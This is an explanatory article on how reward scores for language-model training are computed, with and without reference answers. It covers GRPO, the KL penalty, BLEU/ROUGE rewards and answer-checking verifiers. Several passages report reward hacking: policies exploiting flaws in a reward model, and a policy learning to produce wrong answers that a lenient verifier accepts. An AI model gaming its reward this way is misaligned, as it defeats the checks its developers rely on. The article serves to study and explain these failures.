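# How Reward Models Score Language Model Outputs, With and Without Reference Answers, and What the Scores Reward

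## What a reward score is and where a reference answer enters

A reward score is a number that a training program assigns to text from a language model. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes responses to prompts and the program adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely. By then the model already writes fluently, because it has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text and has usually also been trained to imitate a smaller set of responses that people wrote for that purpose. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards whatever raises the score, which could be correctness but could also be length, even if nobody wanted longer answers.

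Some scores come from comparing the response with a reference answer that somebody supplied in advance, either a full response or just a final answer, such as a year or a number. Other scores use no reference. The standard reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw language models into chat assistants, takes only the prompt and the response as input.

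### The training loop

Researchers call the language model in training the policy. One pass of the loop goes like this:

1. Draw a prompt from the training set and have the policy write one or more responses.
2. Compute a reward for each response.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters slightly, so that responses with a higher reward become more probable and responses with a lower reward less so.

Then the program draws new prompts and repeats, often for thousands of batches.

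An influential version comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who built OpenAI's InstructGPT models from GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 hired contractors wrote good responses, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on those rankings to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The loop then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, took in each prompt with the policy's response and put out one number.

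A reward score has no natural zero. Reward models of this kind usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves those chances unchanged, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so a single score means little without another to compare it with.

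### Four responses to one prompt

Take the prompt "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" and the reference answer "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989." Suppose the policy writes four responses:

- A: "It fell in 1989."
- B: "Great question! The Berlin Wall is one of the most famous structures of the twentieth century, and many people wonder when it fell. The answer is that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989."
- C: "The Berlin Wall fell in 1991."
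- D: "I believe it fell in 1989, though I could be mistaken."

A, B and D are correct and C is wrong, but readers will disagree about how good each answer is. B pads a short answer, and D hedges about a date that anyone can look up, though some readers may like the modesty. A program that checks only for the right year gives A, B, C and D rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1.

### Four ways for a reference to enter

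Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, put the distinction in terms of inputs. A reference-free reward is a function R(q, r) of the query and the response. A reference-based reward is a function R(q, gt, r), where gt is the "ground truth", the reference answer. The extra input can do quite different jobs:

- Text overlap. A program counts the words or phrases that the response shares with the reference. C differs from the reference in a single word, so it does very well.
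- Answer checking. A verifier, which may be a program or a model, decides whether the final answer matches the reference answer. For code, a set of tests usually stands in for the reference.
- A judge with the reference in view. A language model receives the prompt, the response and the reference, and grades the response in the light of all three.
- A baseline. A reward model scores the reference as well as the response, and the reward is how far the response comes out ahead.

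One laboratory may use several of these at once. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a training stage that uses three kinds of reward across more than 20 kinds of task. Rules score things like format, which a program can check precisely. A language model with a reference answer in its prompt grades tasks where a strict rule would reject correct responses for odd phrasing. A reward model trained on human preferences scores a broader range of queries without a reference answer.

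What counts as a reference varies too. For the Berlin Wall question, it is the correct answer. A request for a poem has no correct answer, so the reference serves as a standard for comparison. The *MiniMax-M1* report (2025) pairs open-ended queries with such references, and a judge returns −1, 0 or 1 depending on whether the policy's response is worse than, similar to or better than the reference. The developers chose these references by running a tournament among candidates. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested a judge's grade from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with and without a reference in the judge's prompt. Its references came from experts or stronger language models.

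Seeing a reference answer helps a judge a lot when the question has a definite answer. Yan and colleagues assembled 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and had at least two people check every label. The language model Qwen3-32B classified 95.8% of the responses correctly when its prompt included the reference answer and 78.9% when it did not. Most other judges were 5 to 18 points less accurate without the reference. The smallest, with a billion parameters, did no worse without it but was below chance either way. Reward models with no reference had the easier task of picking the correct response from each pair, and none reached 80%. One of them had scored 93% on RewardBench, a general benchmark of preference pairs, but scored 63% here, where guessing gives 50%. The test set leaves out proofs and open-ended prompts, so these results are weak evidence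 about essays or advice.

A model can also check whether a response matches the reference answer. When reference answers are free-form text, a rule often misses correct responses. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) reports average accuracy of 63.0% for policies trained with its model-based verifier and 58.5% for those trained with a rule.

References can also be used earlier, in training, without being an input to the score. The InstructGPT demonstrations shaped the model that entered the training loop, but the reward model never received them as input. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used answer correctness to label the training data for a reward model. That reward model then scored new responses without a reference answer, though its scores still depended on the answer key used to label its training data.

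A reward can be computed without reference answers or human comparisons. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a model invented its own problems, answered each one several times, and received a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the majority. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication. A control rewarded only for format reached 82.6%, so most of the gain seems to come from the majority vote. In the Berlin Wall example, the majority answer is 1989, so the rewards are again 1, 1, 0, 1. If three of the four responses had given 1991, the same rule would have trained the model to give that wrong answer.

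### The starting policy is not a reference answer

Papers on this subject also use "reference model" or "reference policy" to mean the language model as it was before reinforcement learning began, which is unrelated to a reference answer. "Starting policy" is a less confusing name. The starting policy assigns a probability to every possible response, good or bad, to every prompt, while a reference answer is a piece of text that belongs to one prompt.

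It enters training through a penalty. The usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π writes to it, r(x, y) the reward, and π₀ the starting policy. E stands for the average over prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's: the average, over responses that the policy itself writes, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). The constant β sets the price of moving.

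Suppose the starting policy would write response B one time in a hundred, and after some training the policy writes it one time in ten. The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. With β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, B's reward falls from 1 to about 0.91. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also used 0.04 as its standard setting and tried 0.12 as a strong one, which would reduce B's reward to 0.72. It reports that training struggled to converge at values above 0.12.

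The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point because a reward score is reliable, if at all, only on text that resembles what its designers tested it on. Lambert calls it the most popular safeguard in RLHF implementations as of 2026. Some programs, such as InstructGPT's, subtract it from each reward, and others, such as *DeepSeekMath*'s, add it to the loss as a separate term. The penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. If the starting policy mostly answered 1991, the penalty pulls the policy towards 1991, and only the reward pulls it away. In one variant that *DeepSeekMath* describes, each new round of training measures the penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

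### From rewards to updates

A reward of 1 is good news if the policy usually gets 0 on that prompt and no news if it always gets 1. Training programs therefore convert rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a response did than expected. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO): sample a group of responses to the same prompt and let the group's own average serve as the expectation. The advantage of response i is

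Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean reward in the group and s the standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. In the simplest version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives that response's advantage.

The rewards 1, 1, 0, 1 have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The deviations from the mean are 0.25 for A, B and D and −0.75 for C. Dividing these by the standard deviation gives advantages of 0.58 for each correct response and −1.73 for C. Conventions matter a little, as *OR Else* (2026) observes. Dividing by G − 1 instead of the group size G when computing the standard deviation gives advantages of 0.5 and −1.5.

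A, B and D receive the same reward, so the answer check doesn't train the policy to produce the short answer rather than the padded one, or the plain answer rather than the hedged one.

Now suppose a reward model scores the same responses and gives higher scores to thorough, confident prose. Its invented scores are 1.0 for A, 2.0 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.5 for D. The mean is 1.0, and the advantages are 0 for A, 1.63 for B and −0.82 for both C and D. Training would push the policy towards padding, and would push it away from a correct hedged answer as strongly as from a wrong one.

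In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analyzed the effect of dividing by s when rewards are 0 or 1. If k of the G responses are correct, s equals √(k(G − k)) / G, which for three out of four is the 0.433 above. They proved that the update for the prompt equals the average direction that makes the correct responses more likely, minus the average direction that makes the incorrect ones more likely, with the difference multiplied by s. When all the responses are right, or all are wrong, s is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A policy that answers correctly 75% of the time will produce such a group of four about 32% of the time. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of these groups at 44% for groups of eight.

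Some developers leave out the division by s, a variant known as Dr. GRPO. Lambert explains that when nearly all responses to a prompt are right, or nearly all are wrong, s is small and dividing by it inflates the advantages. By Bay and Yearick's algebra, the update scales with s if the advantages are divided by s and with s² if they aren't, so an evenly split group carries the most weight either way. The division only narrows the gap between that group and the others. For the same difference in directions, the Berlin Wall group gets 87% of an even split's weight with the division and 75% without it.

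Because GRPO compares rewards within a group, using the reference answer's score as a baseline and subtracting it from every reward has no effect. If the reference answer would score 0.8, subtracting 0.8 from all four rewards also lowers their mean by 0.8, so every advantage stays the same. Such a baseline can matter in other methods, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

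A baseline does not cancel out in the subtraction if it enters the reward through a nonlinear function. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trained a model for empathetic conversation, used as its reward the probability that the policy's response beats a fixed reference response. The policy began to exploit flaws in the score at around 4,000 training samples with this reward, compared with around 3,000 with the raw score from the same reward model. In this single comparison, using the probability delayed the exploitation but did not prevent it. The delay may be partly due to the way the probability curve flattens at high scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response four points above the reference already wins with probability 0.98, and two more points add less than 0.02, so the policy gains little by pushing the score to extremes.

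### Selection, proxies and the true reward

A score can also improve outputs without any training. In best-of-n, a program samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 4, A, B and D tie under the answer check, and B wins under the invented reward model. Any measure can serve as the score, including length. Singhal and colleagues included a baseline that sampled eight responses and kept the longest. Best-of-n makes it easy to see what a score favours because the model that writes the responses stays the same.

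The true reward is the one the designer intends. A program can rarely compute it, so the computed reward is a proxy. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) therefore use separate symbols for the reward the designer intends and the reward the verifier emits. They add that the intended reward is itself a choice. If a response reaches the correct answer, 1989, through nonsense, a designer who cares only about final answers will count it as correct, but one who cares about reasoning will not.

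For the Berlin Wall prompt, a sensible true reward might rank A first, then D, then B, with C far behind. None of the scores above gives that order. The answer check gives A and B the same score, word overlap scores C too high, and the invented reward model ranks B first and ties D with C. A proxy with such errors can still be useful, since early in training it and the true reward often rise together. But when training optimizes the proxy too hard, quality usually improves at first and then gets worse, as Lambert describes in *Lecture 9*.

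The main types of score differ in what a developer has to supply and in what comes back:

| Score | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Response, reference text | Degree of overlap, usually 0 to 1 |
| Answer check by rule | Response, reference answer or tests | 0 or 1; for code, sometimes the share of tests passed |
| Answer check by model | Prompt, response, reference answer, a verifier model | 0 or 1, or a probability of a match |
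| Judge with a reference | Prompt, response, reference, a language model | A grade (1 to 10, rescaled to 0 to 1), or −1, 0, 1 |
| Judge without a reference | Prompt, response, a language model | A grade, as above |
| Rubric | Prompt, response, list of criteria for that prompt, a judge | Combined score over the criteria |
| Reward model | Prompt, response; preference pairs to train it | Any real number; only differences carry meaning |
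| Reward model with a baseline | As above, plus a reference response | Score difference, or probability of beating the reference |
| Majority vote | Several responses to one prompt | 1 for agreeing with the commonest answer, otherwise 0 |

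## Scoring by overlap with a reference text

Counting the words an output shares with a reference text takes little computation, and researchers relied on it long before chat assistants existed. They built the two best-known measures, BLEU and ROUGE, to compare translation and summarisation systems without paying people to read all the output. Researchers later used these measures to reward a policy, which proved harder than comparing systems.

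### How BLEU and ROUGE work

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes the computation. BLEU counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, usually for n from 1 to 4. For each n, it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

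Plain precision is easy to cheat. Against the reference "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", the response "the the the the the the" has a precision of 6/6, because every word in it occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count. The reference contains "the" once, so only one of the six earns credit, and p₁ is 1/6. Very short responses are another cheat, since "Berlin" alone has perfect precision. BLEU deals with them through a brevity penalty, BP, which is 1 if the response is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c is the length of the response and r the length of the reference. Long responses need no separate penalty because the extra words already lower the precision. The full score is

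BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

with N usually 4.

Lin's *ROUGE* reversed the count for summaries. ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the response. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall alone was good enough for the contests in which Lin tested it, because they set the length of the summaries, from about 10 words to about 400. Without a set length, a policy could raise its recall just by writing more, so most people now report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

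In the Berlin Wall example, the wrong response C, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1991", shares five of its six words with the six-word reference, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Its precision and recall are both 5/6, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.83. The correct response A, "It fell in 1989", shares three of its four words with the reference, so its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/6, and its F1 is 0.60.

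BLEU with one- and two-word sequences (N = 2) gives a wider gap. Four of C's five word pairs occur in the reference, so its score is √(5/6 · 4/5) = 0.82. Two of A's three pairs match, which gives √(3/4 · 2/3) = 0.71. But A is two words shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty of exp(1 − 6/4) = 0.61 lowers its score to 0.43.

| Response | Words | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU, N = 2 |
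|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, short | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| B: correct, padded | 33 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| C: wrong year | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| D: correct, hedged | 11 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The padded response scores highest on recall, and the wrong one scores highest on the other two measures. If GRPO used the F1 scores as rewards, the advantages would be 0.36 for A, −1.02 for B, 1.47 for C and −0.81 for D, so the update would most strongly reinforce C, the only false answer in the group.

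With the usual N = 4, A's score drops to zero, because its only four-word sequence, "it fell in 1989", doesn't occur in the reference and p₄ is therefore zero. C gets 0.76. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test set, adding up the matches over many sentences before dividing, so zeros are rare. BLEU used as a reward has to score one response at a time, so implementations usually smooth the counts to keep a single zero from making the whole score zero.

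Using several references helps, because BLEU gives credit for an n-gram that occurs in any of them and measures brevity against the reference closest in length. Adding "It fell in 1989" as a second reference raises A's score to 1 and leaves C's at 0.82. But somebody has to think of each phrasing in advance, and a long answer can be phrased in far too many ways to list.

### Why one decisive word counts for so little

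The formulas give every word the same weight. The question asked for the year, but in a six-word answer the year counts for one sixth of the words, the same as "the", and its share shrinks as the answer gets longer. Suppose a 100-word response copies the reference exactly except for one wrong word in the middle. The error breaks the match for one single word, two pairs, three triples and four four-word runs, but BLEU is still 0.97, far higher than a correct answer in the policy's own words would score.

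Overlap scores can also miss changes in word order that change the meaning. Lin gives the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each shares only one word pair with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score, even though the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L distinguishes them, scoring them 0.75 and 0.5. But it fails on "the gunman police killed", which also gets 0.5 because ROUGE-L can count either "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

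People trusted such measures despite examples like these because the measures worked very well for their original purpose. Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between BLEU and human ratings of fluency on French-to-English translations from six systems, one of them a human translator. But they were comparing whole systems, each scored on 100 documents, and over that much text the errors on particular sentences can largely cancel out. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of individual responses, so nothing cancels an error like C's high score.

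Overlap metrics could give more weight to the decisive words, but a reward based on exact matches of those words would still reject many good outputs. The same paper tested a similar metric, which counts only whether names appear as they do in the reference. The metric needed human annotators to mark the names, and even then, professional translators matched each other on only about 80% of names from French and Spanish, and about 60% from Arabic and Chinese.

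*BERTScore* (2019) gives credit for similar tokens as well as identical ones. A neural network called BERT turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. The program then pairs each response token with the most similar reference token, measured by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and averages these similarities to get precision. It computes recall the same way, by pairing each reference token with the most similar response token, and combines the two into an F score, which the paper recommends for translation. "The wall came down" now gets some credit for resembling "the wall fell". It is less clear that BERTScore helps with C. Years from the same period occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are probably close. If so, 1991 would earn partial credit, whereas BLEU gives it none.

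All these measures give a perfect copy of the reference the top score, so if the reference is right, the highest reward goes to a right answer. The problem is how they rank all other answers, which make up nearly everything a policy produces during training.

### Early attempts to train on overlap

Researchers began using overlap as a reward in the mid-2010s because they were training translation systems to predict the next word of a reference translation but judging them by BLEU over whole outputs. BLEU has no gradient for adjusting the system directly, so they used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need one.

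Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained models on BLEU for translation and ROUGE-2 for summarisation. An untrained model almost never produces a good translation by chance, so they first trained the models to imitate the references, then introduced reinforcement learning gradually, beginning with the last words of each sentence. The resulting models beat plain imitation on BLEU and ROUGE, the measures they had been trained on. These scores don't show whether people would have preferred the outputs, and the next two attempts had discouraging results on that question.

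Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described the system behind Google Translate in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. Because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU pools all the sequences of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall, which for the Berlin Wall responses gives 0.33 for A and 0.78 for C. Training on GLEU raised BLEU for English-to-French translation by about a point, but human raters who compared the translations saw no improvement.

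In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarize news using ROUGE-L as the reward. The model trained only on that reward had the best ROUGE-1 score of the versions they compared, 41.2 against 38.3 for a model trained to imitate reference summaries. But people rated its summaries the least readable, at 4.2 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the imitation model and 7.0 for a model trained on a mixture of the two objectives. The imitation objective seems to have kept the mixed model's prose fluent, as the KL penalty does in current methods.

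In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues compared ROUGE with a reward model they had trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They ran best-of-n with increasing n, using each score to choose the best of n summaries, and had people judge the chosen summaries. Quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, with ROUGE than with the reward model.

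A second result from the same work helps explain the first. ROUGE agreed with the human labellers on about 57% of pairs when the summaries came from models trained by imitation, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when they came from models trained on human feedback. The labellers usually preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries to the references, which Reddit users had written. Once a policy writes better than the reference, moving closer to the reference is no longer an improvement, and an overlap score can't measure anything the policy does better.

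### BLEUBERI

For several years, this seemed to settle the question of whether overlap scores could be used for general-purpose training. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reopened the question using references written by strong language models.

They first checked how well BLEU predicts human choices. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. From its public data the team drew about 900 pairs without ties and had several language models write references for the same prompts. Each metric then had to pick a winner from every pair:

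| Method of choosing | Agreement with the human vote |
|---|---|
| Longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives both figures for the larger reward model, one in its introduction and the other in its results. The difference hardly matters, because with 900 pairs each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points. BLEU came close to the reward models and clearly beat picking the longer response. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score did better than either alone, which suggests that their errors differ.

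BLEU had an advantage over the reward models in this comparison because it could compare each response with an answer from a much stronger model, while the reward models had to judge each response unaided. BLEU's performance depended mostly on the reference. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72%, but when the tiny Qwen model wrote the reference, BLEU did worse than counting words.

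The length of the references mattered almost as much as the writer's ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference writers, agreement fell as the gap in length between references and responses grew (a correlation of −0.78). When a reference is several times as long as both responses, both get low scores, and the small difference between the scores depends mostly on which response is longer and on accidental matches.

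In one of the paper's examples, BLEU ranks two responses correctly. A user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better response labelled its two answers by language and gave 6.1 billion, and it scored 0.18. The other gave several figures, including 6.955 billion, and scored 0.10. The n-grams that matched the reference included the language labels and the number 6.1, so BLEU rewarded both the correct fact and the requested format.

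The team repeated the test on 18,219 examples sorted by subject and found that BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning but came closest to the reward models on writing and code. They suspect it struggles with mathematics because the same quantity can be written in many ways. For example, "x = 1/2" and "x = 0.5" are the same answer but share little text, while "x = 1/2" and "x = 1/3" are different answers that look almost identical.

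#### Training on BLEU

The team then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They took 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a public collection in which each prompt has a response that can serve as the reference. Humans wrote just under half of these references and language models wrote the rest. The starting policy answered every prompt, and the team kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU. Training used groups of eight responses of at most 512 tokens each. For comparison they ran the same procedure with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and with random numbers as the reward, and they also trained models to imitate the references directly (supervised fine-tuning). An LLM judge graded the results on four benchmarks of general requests. These are the averages:

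| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Imitation, one pass over the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, BLEU produced nearly as large a gain as the reward model did. The random reward produced almost none, so BLEU's gain isn't a side effect of running GRPO. BLEU trailed the reward model by more on the smaller Qwen model. The Llama model had already been trained to imitate all 50,000 references before GRPO began, and no method improved it much.

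In the paper's main comparison, BLEU beats one pass of imitation on both Qwen models. In an appendix, the team also ran imitation for as many training steps as GRPO, and it did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about the same on Llama. Chang and colleagues rightly point out that no comparison of such different methods is strictly fair. Still, anyone who has the references for a BLEU reward can use them for imitation, which is simpler to run, and these results give little reason to prefer BLEU.

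The choice of prompts had a surprisingly large effect. In runs on 1,000 prompts each, the Qwen 7B model reached 45.3 when trained on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU, 40.7 on random prompts and 33.4 on the prompts with the highest, which is slightly below the starting policy's score. A low initial score often meant that the policy had failed to answer. In one example, it replied to a request for headlines with code and some Korean. Replacing such a response with an attempt at an answer raises BLEU a lot and is a real improvement. When responses are already close to the reference, they differ from it mostly in wording, and there may be little left worth learning. With the reward model, by contrast, choosing harder prompts made almost no difference.

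The choice of references also affected training, though not quite as it had affected agreement with humans. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, references from Claude gave a final score of 42.4, and references from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B gave 41.9. Gemini's gave 34.6, about the same as no training, perhaps partly because they averaged 670 tokens and the policy could write only 512. Even a response of the full 512 tokens would typically lose about a quarter of its score to the brevity penalty. Five references did no better than the collection's single one (44.2 against 45.3). Across the five models that wrote references, the correlation between agreement with humans and the quality of the trained policy was only 0.34, and five data points with that correlation are hardly evidence of a link.

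#### What the trained models wrote

BLEU rewards matching phrases, but training on it didn't teach the policy to simply string phrases together, a problem that seems to have occurred with ROUGE in 2017. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them. One found the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. The second annotator therefore strictly preferred the latter model's response almost half the time. The annotators were co-authors, and they agreed only moderately. The comparison rules out a collapse in quality but doesn't show which model is better.

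The BLEU-trained model also did well on factual accuracy, measured by an automatic checker that split responses into claims and searched the web for support for each. It scored 89.0 on one set of questions, against 87.0 for the reward-model version, and 54.2 against 50.5 on another. The two tied on a third. BLEU can favor accurate responses, despite the Berlin Wall example, because responses in a GRPO group are often similar in style and length, so a fact shared with the reference can decide which scores higher. A single date still has little effect on the score. When asked about the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka but got her birth date wrong, as did the models trained in the other two ways, each with a different date.

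BLEU also does little to discourage small habits. After training, the Qwen 7B model opened 27% of its responses with "Certainly!", which appears in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a tendency the model already had. One extra word in a response of several hundred barely lowers the BLEU score, so the model had little incentive to drop the habit. The reward model didn't prevent this kind of habit either, and the policy trained on it opened 35% of its responses with "Sure!"

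### When overlap is a sensible reward

An overlap score rewards similarity to the reference in everything that shows up in the wording, including facts, format, phrasing and length, without separating one from another. The score is useful when good responses to a prompt resemble each other and bad ones fail in many different ways, as with a weak policy that often ignores the request.

The references should come from a writer who is better than the policy. They did in Chang and colleagues' experiments, but Stiennon and colleagues' best summarisers had become at least as good as the writers of their references. The references should also be about as long as the responses the designer wants, and short enough for the policy to match within its length limit. A laboratory training its strongest model has no stronger model to write the references, but a developer training a small model with access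 to a stronger one can meet both conditions cheaply. References for the 50,000 prompts cost about $350 in total from four commercial models. A fast implementation of BLEU scores a response in under a thousandth of a second, nearly 50 times as fast as the 8-billion-parameter reward model. But that developer should try plain imitation of the stronger model first, and use BLEU only if it adds something.

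Overlap is a poor choice when whether a response is right depends on a few characters. For a date, a sum or a multiple-choice question, it is better to extract the final answer and score only that.

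## Checking a final answer against an answer key

A program that scores only the final answer first has to find it. Mathematics prompts usually include an instruction to put the answer in a LaTeX box, which is easy to search for, and the program extracts the contents. It then normalises the text, compares it with the answer key, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained models on 57,000 mathematics problems in this way. Their program normalised answers by converting fractions to decimals and LaTeX to plain text.

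If the program can't find the final answer in a response, the response gets 0 no matter how good the mathematics is. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method used to extract answers can by itself shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

### When two answers count as equal

Suppose the key says "1/2" and the policy answers "0.5". The result depends on how the program compares them:

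- As strings, the two answers differ, so a correct response gets 0.
- As numbers, both come to 0.5 and the response gets 1. But "0.333" equals 1/3 only if the program tolerates small differences, and a tolerance can let wrong answers through.
- As symbolic expressions, a computer algebra program subtracts one from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. This also works for answers with variables, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1.

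Symbolic comparison still misses many equivalent answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an angle. The key gives π/4, the policy answers 45°, and the rule rejects it. A person who has read the question knows that these are the same angle, but the rule compares only the two answers. In another of the paper's examples, the key gives a count as the binomial coefficient "n choose 4" and the policy writes the same quantity as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

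Many errors come from settings that few people check. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit described by Gupta and Joshi, Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that provably preserved their value. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of them. Xin also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, as a tolerance of one part in ten thousand would allow.

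### How often rule checkers are wrong

Huang and colleagues measured three popular rule checkers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. The mathematics recall figures here are averages over the four datasets:

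| Checker | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math (parses LaTeX) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (parses LaTeX) | 0.99 or higher | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

An answer that passes a rule-based check is almost certainly right, but the check rejects 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and around half or more in general science, where answers are more varied and less often a bare number. It also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems that only those models can solve, whose answers tend to be more complicated. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore get worse as the policy improves.

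The abstract of *TinyV* reports that over 38% of model-generated responses on the Big-Math dataset were false negatives. According to Gupta and Joshi, the denominator is the 226,000 responses that the checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the checker missed 38% of correct answers, and we can't compute the checker's recall without the number of accepted responses.

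### Asking a model whether the answers match

A model-based verifier replaces the rule with a language model. The model receives the reference answer, the extracted answer and sometimes the question, and judges whether the two answers are equivalent. This is easier than grading without a reference because the model doesn't have to solve the problem. Some verifiers reason in words before giving a verdict, and others, called discriminative verifiers, output only the verdict. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a small reasoning model converts 45 degrees to radians, gets π/4, and accepts the answer.

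Models also get easy cases wrong. On one dataset, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters had a recall of 0.77 as the sole verifier, compared with 0.94 for the Hugging Face rule, partly because of excessive reasoning about simple comparisons. The remedy is a hybrid that runs the rule first and uses the model to recheck only the answers the rule rejects. This hybrid had a recall of 0.97, and trusting the rule's acceptances introduces few errors because they are nearly always right.

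Better recall improved the trained policies too. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average score rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rule and to 57.3 with the hybrid, though the hybrid took about 26% more training time. On general science, where the rule misses far more correct answers, a hybrid with a different verifier scored 45.0 against the rule's 41.4. But a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to which verifier to use. One fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than its untuned version, yet the policy trained with it reached only 55.6 because the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

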